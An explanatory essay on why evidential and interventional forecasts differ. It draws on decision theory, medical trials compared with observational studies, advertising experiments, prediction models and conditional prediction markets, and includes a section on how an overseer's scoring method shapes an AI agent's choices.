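A board considering replacing its chief executive usually knows why. It has seen the accounts and may have heard that a large customer is about to leave. An outside advisor sees little of this, so the board's choice gives the advisor evidence about the firm's condition. The evidential and interventional forecasts can therefore differ widely for the advisor even when they are the same for the board.

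In the chief-executive example, a board that knows its firm is in trouble should compare a forecast of 0.50 if it replaces the chief executive with 0.40 if it doesn't. An advisor who knows only the population figures has evidential forecasts of 0.59 and 0.80, which make replacement look 21 percentage points worse. Replacement itself adds 7.5 points on average, but the advisor also takes it as evidence that the firm is in trouble, which subtracts 28.5. If the board read the whole difference as an effect of replacement, it would blame replacement for trouble it already knew about.

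Even an evidentialist should be wary of an outside advisor's evidential forecast, because under evidential decision theory the board should rely on its own evidence, not the advisor's.

An interventional forecast from a poorly informed advisor can also mislead, because it averages over different kinds of firm. Suppose replacement lowered the survival rate of healthy firms from 0.90 to 0.85 instead of raising it to 0.95. The interventional forecasts would then be 0.675 with a replacement and 0.65 without, and a healthy firm that followed them would reduce its chance of survival. The board can prevent this by telling the advisor whether the firm is healthy. Without that information, the interventional forecast still favors the better choice for a firm picked at random, which the evidential forecast may not.

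Price explains why deciders and observers should treat the same choice differently. An observer can predict what a person will do, but Price adopts the view that people cannot predict their own choice while they are still making it, because they could always choose otherwise and prove the prediction wrong. He infers that deciders cannot coherently treat their choice as correlated with anything they could find out beforehand. On his test, a decider may use only the correlations that would remain if a random device made the choice. The link between replacement and hidden trouble would not remain, so a board making the choice should ignore it, but a lender observing the choice should not.

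Some philosophers, including Spencer and Wells in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, reject the premise that people cannot assign probabilities to their own options while deliberating. An advisor can apply the random-device test without settling this dispute, because the test amounts to asking for the interventional forecast.

### Actions the decider would almost never take

The forecasts can differ especially widely for an action the decider would rarely take, because something unusual has usually happened when someone takes it. Suppose one in 1,000 apparently successful firms is concealing a fraud. Firms with a fraud replace their chief executive 90% of the time, and the others do so once in 10,000 cases. A firm survives with probability 0.30 if it has a fraud and 0.95 if it doesn't, whoever runs it.

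Replacement makes no difference to survival in this example, and the interventional forecast is about 0.95 for either choice. The evidential forecast is also about 0.95 if the firm keeps its chief executive, but only about 0.36 if it replaces them. Bayes' rule shows why:

P(fraud | A) / P(no fraud | A) = [P(fraud) / P(no fraud)] × [P(A | fraud) / P(A | no fraud)].

The odds of fraud start at 1 to 999. Replacement is 9,000 times more common at firms with a fraud, so the odds become about 9 to 1. If honest firms replaced successful chief executives less often, the odds would be higher. A user who asks about a bold and unusual plan may therefore get an evidential forecast that mostly describes the desperate people who try such plans.

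If the advisor is certain that the decider will never take the action, the evidential forecast is undefined. P(Y | A) is the probability of Y and A together divided by the probability of A, which here is zero divided by zero. Christiano (*EDT vs CDT 2*, 2018) calls the problem of conditioning on the impossible an important argument for CDT. The interventional forecast is still defined, because the do-operator replaces the equation for A no matter how likely A was under that equation. But no records exist of what happens after an action that nobody takes, so the advisor has to rely on a theory of how the action works.

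Adding a little chance to the decision ensures that the evidential forecast is defined, but the forecast may still be an inaccurate guide to effects. Suppose a lottery forced 1% of the successful firms to replace their chief executive and left the rest to decide as before. About 8% of the firms with a replacement would still have a fraud, compared with 0.1% of all firms, and the evidential forecast for replacement would be about 0.90. To get 0.95, the advisor would have to consider only the firms that the lottery picked.

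### The friend who can see into the boxes

Sometimes the advisor knows more than the decider. In one causalist argument, a friend can see into Newcomb's opaque box and would always recommend taking both boxes. Schwarz sets out the principle behind this argument in *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*, a blog post on a book by the evidentialist Arif Ahmed. The principle is that someone who would prefer A to B given every possible answer to some question should prefer A to B without knowing the answer.

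People who violate this principle can end up paying to undo their own plans. Suppose the decider registers a choice, then learns what is in the opaque box, and can then switch for a small fee. An evidentialist would want to register one box and stick to it, but after learning the contents would pay to switch to both boxes.

Evidentialists can reply that the principle is false for news value, even in ordinary data. In the chief-executive example, replacement is better news about each kind of firm but worse news to an outsider who does not know which kind the firm is. Schwarz accepts that the principle fails for news value, and concludes that news value does not measure how worthwhile a choice is. The failure is particularly awkward for an advisor, because one that ranked options by its evidential forecasts would recommend keeping the chief executive before it asked whether the firm was in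 trouble, and a replacement afterwards, whatever the answer.

Ahmed also offers a counterexample that does not depend on news value. Before a battle, a soldier can spend money on armour or on drink. The armour would greatly improve the chance of survival, so the soldier should clearly buy it. But suppose a time-traveller first reveals whether the soldier will survive. Armour then seems a waste of money if the soldier will die, and unnecessary if the soldier will live. Ahmed concludes that people should not always do what they know a better-informed adviser would recommend.

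Schwarz is not persuaded. A soldier who hears that he will die and decides against armour should expect to die in an attack that armour might have stopped, which is a reason to regret the decision. If he decides to buy armour, he should expect to die wearing it, and drink looks better. So the bad news does not give him a settled preference for drink, and the case does not refute the principle. The time-traveller's information also differs from the friend's in a way that matters for advice, because armour influences whether the soldier survives, whereas taking both boxes does not influence what is in them.

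Information about how a choice will turn out can also lead evidentialists into bad bets. In Schwarz's example, a bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. A perfect predictor first tells the bettor whether the bet will win. EDT favours the Red Sox either way, since winning $2 is better than $1 and losing $1 is better than $2. But if the Yankees win nine games in ten, betting on them earns an average of 70 cents a game, while betting on the Red Sox loses 70 cents. Ahmed replies that what people can foresee depends on their evidence. On this view, a bettor who knows that the bet will win can foresee a larger prize from the Red Sox.

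A more radical evidentialist reply is that the friend has no fact to report about which option is really best. Ahmed and Spencer (2020), in *Objective Value is Always Newcombizable*, argue that EDT is incompatible with the idea that options have objective values. They disagree about what to conclude, and one is inclined to give up objective values. Few people asking for advice would readily accept this, because they usually assume one option would in fact turn out better and hope the advisor can help identify it.

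Spencer and Wells make that assumption and use it to defend taking both boxes. They hold that if people can know which option would actually yield the most, and would still know it after choosing that option, they should choose it. The decider in Newcomb's problem can know that taking both boxes would yield the most without knowing what is in them.

Spencer and Wells also describe a case where the imaginary-friend method gives the decider no answer. An envelope contains $40, and boxes A and B contain $100 between them. A predictor puts the whole $100 in B if it expects the decider to take A, and in A if it expects the decider to take B. If it expects the decider to take the envelope, it puts $50 in each box. CDT never favours the envelope, because the expected contents of the two boxes add up to $100, so at least one of them is worth $50 or more. But a decider who takes either box should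 expect to find it empty. Spencer and Wells recommend the envelope. A friend who could see inside the boxes would never recommend it, but the decider cannot work out which box the friend would recommend.

### How an overseer's scores shape an agent's choices

The same question also arises in training, when an AI developer decides how to reward a system for its choices. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, studies an agent that picks the action for which it expects the highest score from an overseer. The overseer scores the action by estimating how much value it achieved. The overseer can calculate this estimate by conditioning on the action or by treating the action as an intervention, and the agent can predict its score in either way. The agent and the overseer could therefore use different decision theories.

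Whether the agent's decision theory or the overseer's determines the action depends on what the overseer sees. Suppose the agent faces Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 90% of the time, and the overseer sees only which boxes the agent takes. The overseer's method of calculating the score then determines what the agent does. An overseer who conditions on the action gives a score of 900,000 for one box and 101,000 for both. Taking one box causes the higher score, so the agent takes one box whether it follows EDT or CDT. An overseer who uses the do-operator gives 1,000 more for taking both boxes, so both kinds of agent take both.

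If the overseer sees the money before scoring, both methods score the agent by the amount it received. An agent that follows EDT then expects a higher score from taking one box, while an agent that follows CDT expects a higher score from taking both, so the agent's own decision theory determines its choice. Oesterheld proves both results for any overseer who knows at least as much as the agent. If the overseer's score depends partly on the action and partly on what happened, developers need to get both the agent's decision theory and the overseer's right.

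By the same reasoning, if a rater scored recommendations to boards before seeing any results, evidential scores could teach an advisor to recommend keeping the chief executive, while interventional scores could teach it to recommend a replacement. Oesterheld points out that once the action has happened, even a causalist agrees that conditioning gives the most accurate estimate of what it achieved. So to make the agent choose as CDT recommends, a causalist overseer who sees only the action has to give scores that are less accurate as estimates.

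Developers who want the overseer's judgement to prevail should have the overseer score actions before seeing their results, but this makes the scores less accurate and may slow learning. The proof concerns a single decision by an agent that already has a model of the world, and Oesterheld left open which decision theory real learning algorithms follow. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, later studied that question for algorithms that learn to estimate the value of each action.

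### When others predict the decider

The case for evidential advice is strongest when the decider's choice is evidence about something that matters and no further information would remove that connection. Suzie's bet on the past is an example, because an advisor who gave her only interventional forecasts would lead her to a sure loss. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* proposes a hybrid theory for such cases. It uses EDT on the assumption that facts beyond the decider's influence determine the choice, and CDT on the assumption that they do not.

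Price would also give evidential advice if the predictor could foresee even a choice made by a random device. Realistic predictors cannot do that, and Price's test favours taking both boxes against them.

People in business and politics often predict what someone will decide by working out what advice that person will get. Suppose a supplier is thinking of demanding an extra $20,000 from a customer who could switch to a competitor at a cost of $30,000. Once the supplier makes the demand, paying is cheaper for the customer than switching. But before making the demand, the supplier can ask a public AI model what it would advise a customer in this position. The supplier has a reason to make the demand if the model would recommend paying, and a reason not to if it would recommend switching and customers usually follow its advice.

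An interventional forecast can account for this, even though it looks like an argument for evidential advice. The relevant intervention is on the advice policy, the rule for what the advisor recommends in each kind of case. Changing the policy changes what the supplier expects, and so whether it makes the demand. The policy has to be in place before the supplier decides. But if the supplier makes the demand anyway, a customer who follows the advice loses $30,000 instead of $20,000.

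### One advisor with many users

A single AI system may give the same advice to thousands of people with the same problem. Oesterheld notes that successful software normally exists in many copies, so AI may make such problems more common.

Spencer and Wells describe a commuter who can go home by either of two highways or by a ferry. One highway is slightly faster than the ferry and the other is much slower, but the faster highway varies from day to day. Commuters think alike, so whichever highway this commuter takes, the other is probably faster. An advisor with many users can create the same difficulty. Suppose 4,000 commuters normally take a ferry that takes 60 minutes. Each highway takes 30 minutes when empty, plus one minute for every 100 drivers. The table shows what different interventions would achieve.

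| Intervention | Journey time for those affected |
|---|---|
| One commuter takes highway A, and the rest take the ferry | 30 minutes |
| The advisor sends everyone to highway A | 70 minutes |
| The advisor flips a coin for each commuter to pick a highway | 50 minutes |

The forecast of 30 minutes is correct for a single commuter, but an advisor that gave it to everyone would make all of them later than usual. If the advisor then noticed the traffic and sent everyone to highway B, the congestion would only move there. The coin flips give the best result of the three policies, and no commuter could then save time by switching.

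An evidential forecast could also account for the crowding. Once everyone used the advisor, one commuter taking highway A would be evidence that many others had too. But the forecast would also reflect any other reason people take that highway, such as good weather, which may itself shorten the journey. An interventional forecast for the policy includes the crowding and leaves out the misleading effect of the weather.

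The organisation that runs the advisor controls the policy, so the policy is usually the right thing for it to evaluate. A single user controls only one journey, so they need a forecast for that journey, given the advice that everyone else is getting. The two kinds of intervention lead to the same advice when users do not affect one another. In the chief-executive example, the figures of 0.725 and 0.65 already describe what would happen if every firm followed the same advice. In a real economy, they might stop being accurate if thousands of firms tried to hire from the same small pool of experienced candidates.

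Policies can also set users' interests against one another. If one advisor counsels both prisoners from the earlier example and they always follow its advice, each gets 1 year in prison under a policy of recommending silence and 5 years under a policy of recommending confession. CDT favours silence when applied to the policy. But either prisoner could go free by confessing while the other followed the advice to stay silent. A prisoner who wanted a loyal advisor might object to one that chose the policy best for both.

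Evaluating the policy does not cover correlations between separate advisors. Two companies might train similar systems on similar data, so that both usually give the same advice even though neither company controls the other's system. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose that deciders treat their choice as the output of a mathematical function and ask which output would be best. If both systems compute the same function, this method counts the effects of both. Oesterheld describes how to represent this in a causal diagram by adding a variable for the shared algorithm's output, with arrows to everything the copies do. An intervention on that variable changes all the copies at once. Causalists can object that nobody can intervene on an algorithm's output in this way, because a developer can change only the copies it controls. It is also unclear how much of the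 correlation the shared variable should explain when the systems are only similar.

### Reporting both forecasts

An advisor could avoid choosing between the forecasts by reporting both and explaining why they differ. It could tell the board that 59% of firms that replaced their chief executive survived, compared with 80% of firms that did not. It could then say that it expects replacement to raise an average firm's chance of survival from 65% to 72.5%, and that the forecasts differ because troubled firms replace their chief executives more often. The board could also see which figures come directly from the records and which depend on a causal assumption.

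Giving a board two pairs of numbers without explaining them could do harm. The board might treat them as two opinions and average them, which gives about 0.66 with a replacement and 0.725 without, and so brings back the wrong ranking. It might also use the lower figure to be cautious, but it should not lower its own estimate merely because other boards usually make this choice when their firms are in trouble.

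The explanation is most useful if it leads the board to supply the missing fact. Once the board hears that hidden trouble accounts for the gap, it can tell the advisor whether its firm is in trouble, and the two forecasts will then agree. If the board would rather keep this confidential, the advisor can give separate forecasts for troubled and healthy firms and let the board pick the pair that applies.

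## How far wrong can forecasts from observational data go?

An advisor making an interventional forecast for a board usually has only observational data. Adjusting for recorded confounders should help, but the records do not show whether an important one is missing. The size of the error can be measured only by comparing the forecast with a later randomised trial of the same action. There are many such comparisons in medicine and online advertising.

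### Hormone therapy and heart disease

Doctors prescribe oestrogen, often combined with a progestin, to relieve the symptoms of menopause. In the 1980s and 1990s, several observational studies suggested that these hormones also protected the heart. Grodstein, Stampfer and colleagues (1996), in *Postmenopausal estrogen and progestin use and the risk of cardiovascular disease*, followed 59,337 American nurses for up to 16 years. After adjusting for confounders, they estimated that women who took both hormones had 0.39 times the risk of major coronary heart disease of women who took none (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.78). Suissa (2012), in *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*, cites a 1998 analysis that pooled many observational studies and put the figure at 0.66.

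The Women's Health Initiative then ran a trial, reported in *Risks and benefits of estrogen plus progestin in healthy postmenopausal women* (2002), that randomly assigned 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to the two hormones or a placebo. Over an average of 5.2 years, women in the hormone group developed coronary heart disease at 1.29 times the rate of the placebo group (confidence interval 1.02 to 1.63), or about 7 extra cases a year for every 10,000 women. A doctor who relied on the nurses' data would have expected the risk to fall by more than half. The trial is stronger evidence against a large benefit than for harm, because the interval only just excludes 1, which would mean no effect, and a later count for the whole treatment period gave a ratio of 1.18, with an interval that included 1.

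Later analyses found that much of the gap came from differences in how long the women had been taking hormones. Confounding may also have contributed, since women who choose to take hormones may be healthier or richer than women who don't. *Combined postmenopausal hormone therapy and cardiovascular disease* (Prentice, Langer and colleagues, 2005) compared the trial with an observational study of 53,054 women that the same organisation had run alongside it. After adjustment for age alone, the observational estimates for heart disease, stroke and blood clots were 39–48% lower than the trial's. The extra risk was greatest soon after women started the hormones, and the observational estimates mostly reflected longer-term use, while the trial's reflected shorter-term use. After accounting for time since starting and for confounders, the estimates were fairly similar, although some difference remained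 for stroke.

In *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008) reanalyzed the nurses' data as a series of small trials. In each, they compared women who had just started the hormones with eligible women who had not. The hazard ratio (the ratio between the two groups' rates of disease) was 1.42 in the first two years and 0.96 over the whole follow-up. Both confidence intervals included 1, but neither estimate was close to the original 0.39.

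The same records could support a much better forecast once the analysts asked what happens to a woman who starts taking hormones, instead of how women who take them fare. But they did this work after the trial had shown that something was wrong, and a doctor in 1996 didn't have that warning.

### Counting survivors as a benefit

Other errors come from how analysts define the group that took an action. Suissa describes a study of patients who had left hospital after treatment for a chronic lung disease. The study counted patients as users of inhaled steroids if they filled a prescription within 90 days. Users had to live long enough to fill it, so their follow-up included a period in which none of them could have died. Epidemiologists call the resulting error immortal time bias.

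Suissa illustrates the size of this bias with rounded figures. Users and non-users of the steroids each contribute 9,000 person-years, with 1,000 deaths among users and 1,400 among non-users. The death rates are 11.1 and 15.6 per 100 person-years, so the steroids appear to cut deaths by 29%. But if users waited 45 days on average for their first prescription, 1,500 of their person-years came before they took the steroids. Moving those years to the non-user group makes both rates 13.3, and the apparent benefit disappears. A later randomised trial of 6,112 patients also found no reduction in deaths from the steroids alone.

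The same mistake is easy to make with firms. A firm that replaces its chief executive two years into a three-year study must have survived the first two years. If an advisor counted it as a "replacement" firm from the start, replacement would look safer than it is.

### Vitamin D and mortality

*Vitamin D and Health Outcomes*, a 2026 review, reports that the groups with the lowest blood levels of vitamin D have a risk of death about 30–70% higher than the groups with the highest. Large trials of supplements have found little or no benefit. *The D-Health Trial*, a summary from Britain's Specialist Pharmacy Service, describes a trial in which 21,315 older Australians took a monthly dose of vitamin D or a placebo for five years. In the vitamin D group 5.3% died, compared with 5.1% in the placebo group. *Vitamin D Status and Mortality* describes an American trial of 25,871 people that gave a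 hazard ratio for death of 0.99 (0.87 to 1.12). *Vitamin D Supplementation and Its Impact on Mortality and Cardiovascular Outcomes* pooled 80 trials and found that supplements lowered the odds of death by about 5%.

A likely reason for the gap is that illness both shortens life and keeps people out of the sun, which is a main source of vitamin D. But the trials and the cohorts are not fully comparable. In the cohorts, most of the extra risk is among people with very low levels. Only 12.7% of the participants in the American trial had less than 50 nanomoles per litre, so that trial provides little evidence about what supplements do for people who lack the vitamin.

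### Advertising on Facebook

*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) tested whether richer records would solve the problem, using 663 advertising experiments on Facebook and more than 5,000 facts about each user. Each experiment randomly selected which users the campaign could reach. The researchers measured the effect of the ads using the random control group, then tried to recover the same effect without that group by comparing users who saw the ads with users who could have seen them but did not.

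These two groups differ because Facebook's auctions favour showing an ad to people likely to respond, many of whom would have bought anyway. The researchers tried to adjust for this in two ways. Propensity score matching compares users who had a similar estimated chance of seeing the ad. Double machine learning predicts both who sees the ad and who responds, then relates the errors in one prediction to the errors in the other. The table gives the median lift, where lift is the percentage by which the ads raised the response rate among people who saw them.

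| Type of response | Randomised experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Many experiments measured several responses, which gave 1,673 comparisons. Double machine learning differed significantly from the experiment in about 75% of them, and matching in about 89%. Adjustment still came closer to the truth than the raw difference between the two groups in roughly four comparisons out of five. But if an advertiser needed a 20% lift in purchases to cover its costs, relying on double machine learning would have led it to buy the median campaign and lose money.

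Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods. Whether a user sees an ad depends on the state of a particular auction at a particular moment. Advertising platforms do not usually keep those details, and thousands of facts about the user could not replace them.

### When observational estimates agree with trials

Forecasts from observational data have been more accurate in medicine when researchers copy the design of a trial. In a target trial emulation, they write down the rules of a randomised trial, such as who may join, when treatment starts and what the treatment is compared with, and apply those rules to health records. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, compared 106 emulations with their corresponding trials. On average the emulations gave neither larger nor smaller effects than the trials,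 and in 84 pairs the difference was within the range that chance would often produce. The correlation between the two sets of results was 0.58 overall and 0.83 among the 62 pairs in which the emulation followed the trial's design closely.

Observational estimates can agree well with trial results on average and still be far off in single cases. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* examined 29 reviews of drug research and found that observational effects were typically 0.92 times those in trials. Yet 43% of the comparisons met its definition of an extreme difference. An advisor usually needs a forecast about one drug, so the spread of these differences matters more than their average.

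Some of the remaining disagreement has causes other than confounding. Wang and colleagues analysed 29 trials and their emulations from American insurance claims, and found that three features of the trials explained much of the difference. Some trials started treatment in hospital, where insurance claims do not record it, and some tested drugs that take a long time to work. Others made patients stop their existing medicine at the start, which doctors seldom do in ordinary practice. The estimates from those trials and from the records are for different interventions, so both could be right.

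The emulations probably do better than the Facebook estimates because most of them compare two drugs for the same illness. Patients on either drug have seen a doctor and need treatment, so the choice between the drugs reveals less about their health than the choice between a drug and nothing. Selection also makes the emulations look more accurate than they otherwise would. According to *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials*, the researchers behind the insurance-claims project picked trials whose outcomes, treatments and entry rules they could find in the claims. Only 17 of the 49 studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed had a publicly registered protocol. In the others, analysts who knew the trial's result may have kept adjusting their methods until their estimates matched it.

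### Prediction models that guide treatment

Hospitals also use models that predict a patient's outcome without estimating the effect of any treatment. These can be accurate and still give dangerous advice. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, a 2015 paper by Rich Caruana and colleagues, describes an example from the 1990s. Researchers trained several models on the records of pneumonia patients so that hospitals could admit those at high risk of dying and treat the rest at home. One model learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk of dying. Sending them home because of their low predicted risk would have deprived them of the care that kept the risk low. The researchers decided not to use their most accurate model, a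 neural network, because it might have learned the same pattern and others that they could not see.

*The risks of risk assessment* (2024) calls such problems "causal blind spots". In the chief-executive example, they arise under three common ways of building a model. A model that ignores the action gives every firm a survival chance of 0.695, which is correct only while boards continue to replace chief executives as they do now. A model that includes the action as a predictor gives the evidential forecasts, 0.59 and 0.80. A model built only from firms that kept their chief executive gives 0.80, although only 65% of firms would survive if they all kept theirs.

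The medical alternative is prediction under intervention, which estimates P(Y | do(A), x), where x is what the doctor knows about the patient before choosing. Researchers list the treatments under consideration and estimate the patient's risk under each, using a trial or adjusting for confounders. They also have to specify what happens later, because "no statin today" and "no statin for ten years" are different interventions. If a calculator of heart-disease risk is built from records in which some patients start taking statins after their first visit, its forecast may be too low for a patient who will never take them. Such forecasts are harder to check than ordinary ones because each patient's record shows the outcome of only one of the options.

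### How a harmful model can pass its tests

Hospitals often judge a model by whether it still predicts well once doctors are using it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that this test can approve a model that leads to earlier deaths. In the paper's main example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts survival from tumour growth, and treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops giving it to the patients it helps.

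In an invented example, half the patients have slow-growing tumours and a 70% chance of surviving six months with or without radiotherapy. The other half have fast-growing tumours and a 40% chance with radiotherapy or 20% without. When the hospital treats everyone, 55% of patients survive six months. After it starts using the model, it stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours, and survival falls to 45%.

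Yet the model now separates survivors from non-survivors better. A common measure of this is the chance that a random survivor had a higher predicted survival than a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. This chance rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because the patients with the worse forecast now do even worse. A hospital that tracked only this measure would think the model had improved.

A second test is whether the model is well calibrated, meaning that 40% of the patients with a forecast of 0.40 survive. The model in this example would fail, because only 20% do. But a helpful model can fail too. If doctors give an effective drug to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of them will have one than the model predicted. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in the setting they study, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it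 has not changed anyone's outcome, and so was useless for choosing treatment. Their proofs cover a simple case, in which doctors previously treated either everyone or no one and the model adds one yes-or-no fact about the patient. Simulations suggested that harmful models can pass the first test even when treatment effects are not extreme.

Using a model can also prevent the collection of evidence that would correct it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that denies patients a machine that adds oxygen to their blood if their predicted chance of survival is below 10%. If the machines later improve enough to help these patients, the records will not show it, because none of them receives the treatment.

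### Why more data does not solve the problem

More records reduce random error but not the error from confounding. With 500 firms that replaced their chief executive, the 95% margin around the survival rate of 0.59 is about 4 percentage points either way. With 500,000 firms, the margin is about 0.14 points, but the estimate is still 13.5 points below the interventional forecast of 0.725. The Facebook study had about 7.9 billion observations.

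Different causal structures can produce the same records. If the records leave out hidden trouble at the firms, they look the same whether replacing the chief executive helps firms or harms them. Any method that uses only these records, however sophisticated, must give the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one. To tell the cases apart, the advisor needs an assumption, a different kind of record or an experiment.

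### What the records establish without assumptions

The records do rule out some answers. Half the firms replaced their chief executive, and 59% of those survived. Nobody knows how the other half would have fared with a replacement, but between none and all of them would have survived. If q is that unknown share, then

P(survival | do(replace)) = 0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × q.

Setting q to 0 gives 0.295 and setting it to 1 gives 0.795. For keeping the chief executive, the same reasoning starts from 0.5 × 0.80 and gives a range of 0.40 to 0.90. Economists call these ranges Manski bounds, after Charles Manski.

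The ranges overlap too much to show which option is better. Replacement could lower survival by as much as 60.5 percentage points (0.295 against 0.90) or raise it by as much as 39.5 (0.795 against 0.40). For any yes-or-no outcome and any two options, the range for the difference is exactly 100 points wide and includes zero, so the records never settle which option is better, however many there are. They do halve the range, which would run from −100 to +100 points without them.

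### Narrowing the range

Even a weak assumption can narrow the range of possible effects. Suppose the board is confident that firms that replace their chief executive are, if anything, in worse shape than firms that don't, so that if both groups made the same choice, the first would survive at no higher a rate than the second. Then at least 59% of the firms that kept their chief executive would have survived a replacement, and at most 80% of the firms that replaced theirs would have survived without doing so. Replacement would therefore lower the survival rate by at most the observed gap of 21 points.

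Adjusting for measured confounders narrows the range further, but only if the advisor assumes it has measured enough of them. Adjusting only for late payments to suppliers, the imperfect sign of trouble used earlier, gives survival of about 0.66 with a replacement and 0.72 without. This removes just over half the error in the raw comparison, but the result still favours the wrong option.

| Assumption | Survival if replaced | Survival if kept | Effect of replacement, in points |
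|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.295 to 0.795 | 0.40 to 0.90 | −60.5 to +39.5 |
| Firms that replace are in no better shape | 0.59 to 0.795 | 0.40 to 0.80 | −21 to +39.5 |
| Late payments are the only confounder (false) | 0.66 | 0.72 | −6 |
| Trouble is the only confounder, and the records include it | 0.725 | 0.65 | +7.5 |

The third row's assumption is false, although its single number makes it look more informative than the second row. An advisor that reported only "−6" would hide the false assumption from the board.

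Sensitivity analysis measures how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. In the simplest version, the error from a hidden factor is the amount by which it lowers survival, multiplied by how much more common it is among firms that replaced their chief executive. A factor that lowers survival by 30 points would have to be 70 points more common among those firms to account for the whole raw gap of 21 points. In the example, trouble lowers survival by 47.5 points on average and is 60 points more common, so the error is 28.5 points, which is enough to reverse the ranking. A board cannot tell from the records whether such a factor exists, but if it knows its industry, it may be able to judge whether one is plausible.

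Some observational findings easily withstand the suggestion that a hidden trait explains them. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues considered whether such a trait caused both smoking and lung cancer. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. To account for the whole difference, the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and nobody had found a trait like that.

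A natural experiment is an event outside anyone's control that changes the action more or less at random. For example, chance decides which of their parents' gene variants people inherit, and some variants affect vitamin D levels. Sofianopoulou, Kaptoge and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating dose—response relationships for vitamin D with coronary heart disease*, used these variants to study 386,406 people. They divided the variants' association with death by their association with vitamin D levels, which gives the effect of vitamin D if the variants influence death in no other way. Observational data from 33 cohorts had linked low vitamin D levels to higher mortality. In the genetic analysis, an extra 10 nanomoles per litre multiplied the odds of death by 0.99 (0.95 to 1.02), with no clear benefit even for people with low levels.

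The paper replaced an earlier version that reported a benefit for those people. The earlier method assumed that the variants change everyone's vitamin D by the same amount, but in one large dataset the variants' effect was five times as strong in the tenth of people with the highest levels as in the tenth with the lowest. Natural experiments therefore rely on assumptions too. *Vitamin D and Health Outcomes* still describes the genetic evidence as mixed.

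Advisors can also learn from experiments on similar cases. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023), in *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, trained a model on 2,226 advertising experiments to predict how many extra sales or other responses a campaign would produce per dollar. The model accounted for 88% of the variation between campaigns it had not seen. The industry's usual method, which credits an ad with purchases in the week after a click, accounted for 19%. The model can use clicks and other events that happen after people see an ad because it learns from the experiments how those events relate to the true effect. An ordinary adjustment of observational data should not include them. Researchers have also asked language models to predict the results of trials.

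This approach works only if new cases resemble the ones in the experiments. Advertisers that run experiments may differ from those that don't. No comparable collection of experiments exists for chief executives, because boards do not replace them at random.

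## Why can conditional markets mislead the people who act on them?

A board that cannot run an experiment could consult a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if some event happens. The price serves as a forecast because anyone who thinks it is wrong can make money by trading. A conditional market works the same way, except that it refunds every bet unless a stated condition comes about, such as the board replacing its chief executive. Traders who want to make money will set the price at the evidential forecast, P(Y | A), which the board could mistake for a forecast of what the replacement would achieve.

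### What a refunded bet is worth

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti analysed bets of this kind, and Fusco (2024), in *Decision and Tenable Conditionals*, gives the equation for their fair price. Suppose a contract costs k. It pays $1 if the board does A and Y follows, and nothing if the board does A and Y does not follow. If the board does not do A, the buyer gets k back. The price is fair if it equals what the buyer can expect to receive:

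k = P(Y and A) × 1 + P(A and not Y) × 0 + P(not A) × k.

Moving the last term to the left gives k × P(A) = P(Y and A), so k = P(Y and A) / P(A), which is P(Y | A). The refund removes the cases without A from the calculation, but it doesn't correct for the reasons people do A.

In the chief-executive example, half the firms replace their chief executive, and 29.5% of all firms do so and survive. A contract that pays $1 if the firm survives, and is refunded if the firm doesn't replace its chief executive, is therefore worth 0.295 / 0.50, or 59 cents. The matching contract for keeping the chief executive is worth 80 cents. A trader who paid 72.5 cents for the first contract, because that is the correct interventional forecast, would get a refund half the time and lose an average of 13.5 cents the other half. So even if every trader knew that replacement helps firms, the prices would make it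 look harmful.

In his 2002 slides *Conditional Markets*, the economist Robin Hanson gets the same price without refunds. In his example, a government is considering moving its troops. One claim pays $1 if the troops move and war follows, and another pays $1 if the troops move. The rate at which traders swap the first for the second is the probability of war given that the troops move. Hanson advises comparing it with the rate for leaving the troops where they are.

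### Decision markets and futarchy

In a 1999 article, "Decision Markets", Hanson had proposed using such comparisons to advise decisions. He later gave the name futarchy to a form of government based on them. As *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, from Manifold's newsletter, describes it, voters and their representatives would choose a measure of national welfare, people would bet on how each proposed policy would affect that measure, and the government would adopt the policies with the best prices. Companies could use the same method to choose a chief executive, with the share price as the measure. The prices can be binding or only advisory.

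In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson describes a distortion he calls decision selection bias, which he recalls discussing in a talk in October 1999. If the people who decide know something that the traders don't, their decision will be evidence of what they know, and traders will allow for that in their prices.

Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* illustrates the problem with a board that knows exactly what its firm's shares would be worth with and without the chief executive, while traders know only the range of possible values. In a simple version, the shares will be worth $100 if the board dismisses the chief executive, and either $130 or $60, with equal probability, if it doesn't. An outsider should prefer dismissal, because the shares would be worth only $95 on average if the chief executive stayed. But the board will keep the chief executive only if it knows that the shares will be worth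 $130. The contract for keeping the chief executive is therefore worth $130 and the one for dismissal $100, which is the wrong ranking for anyone without the board's knowledge.

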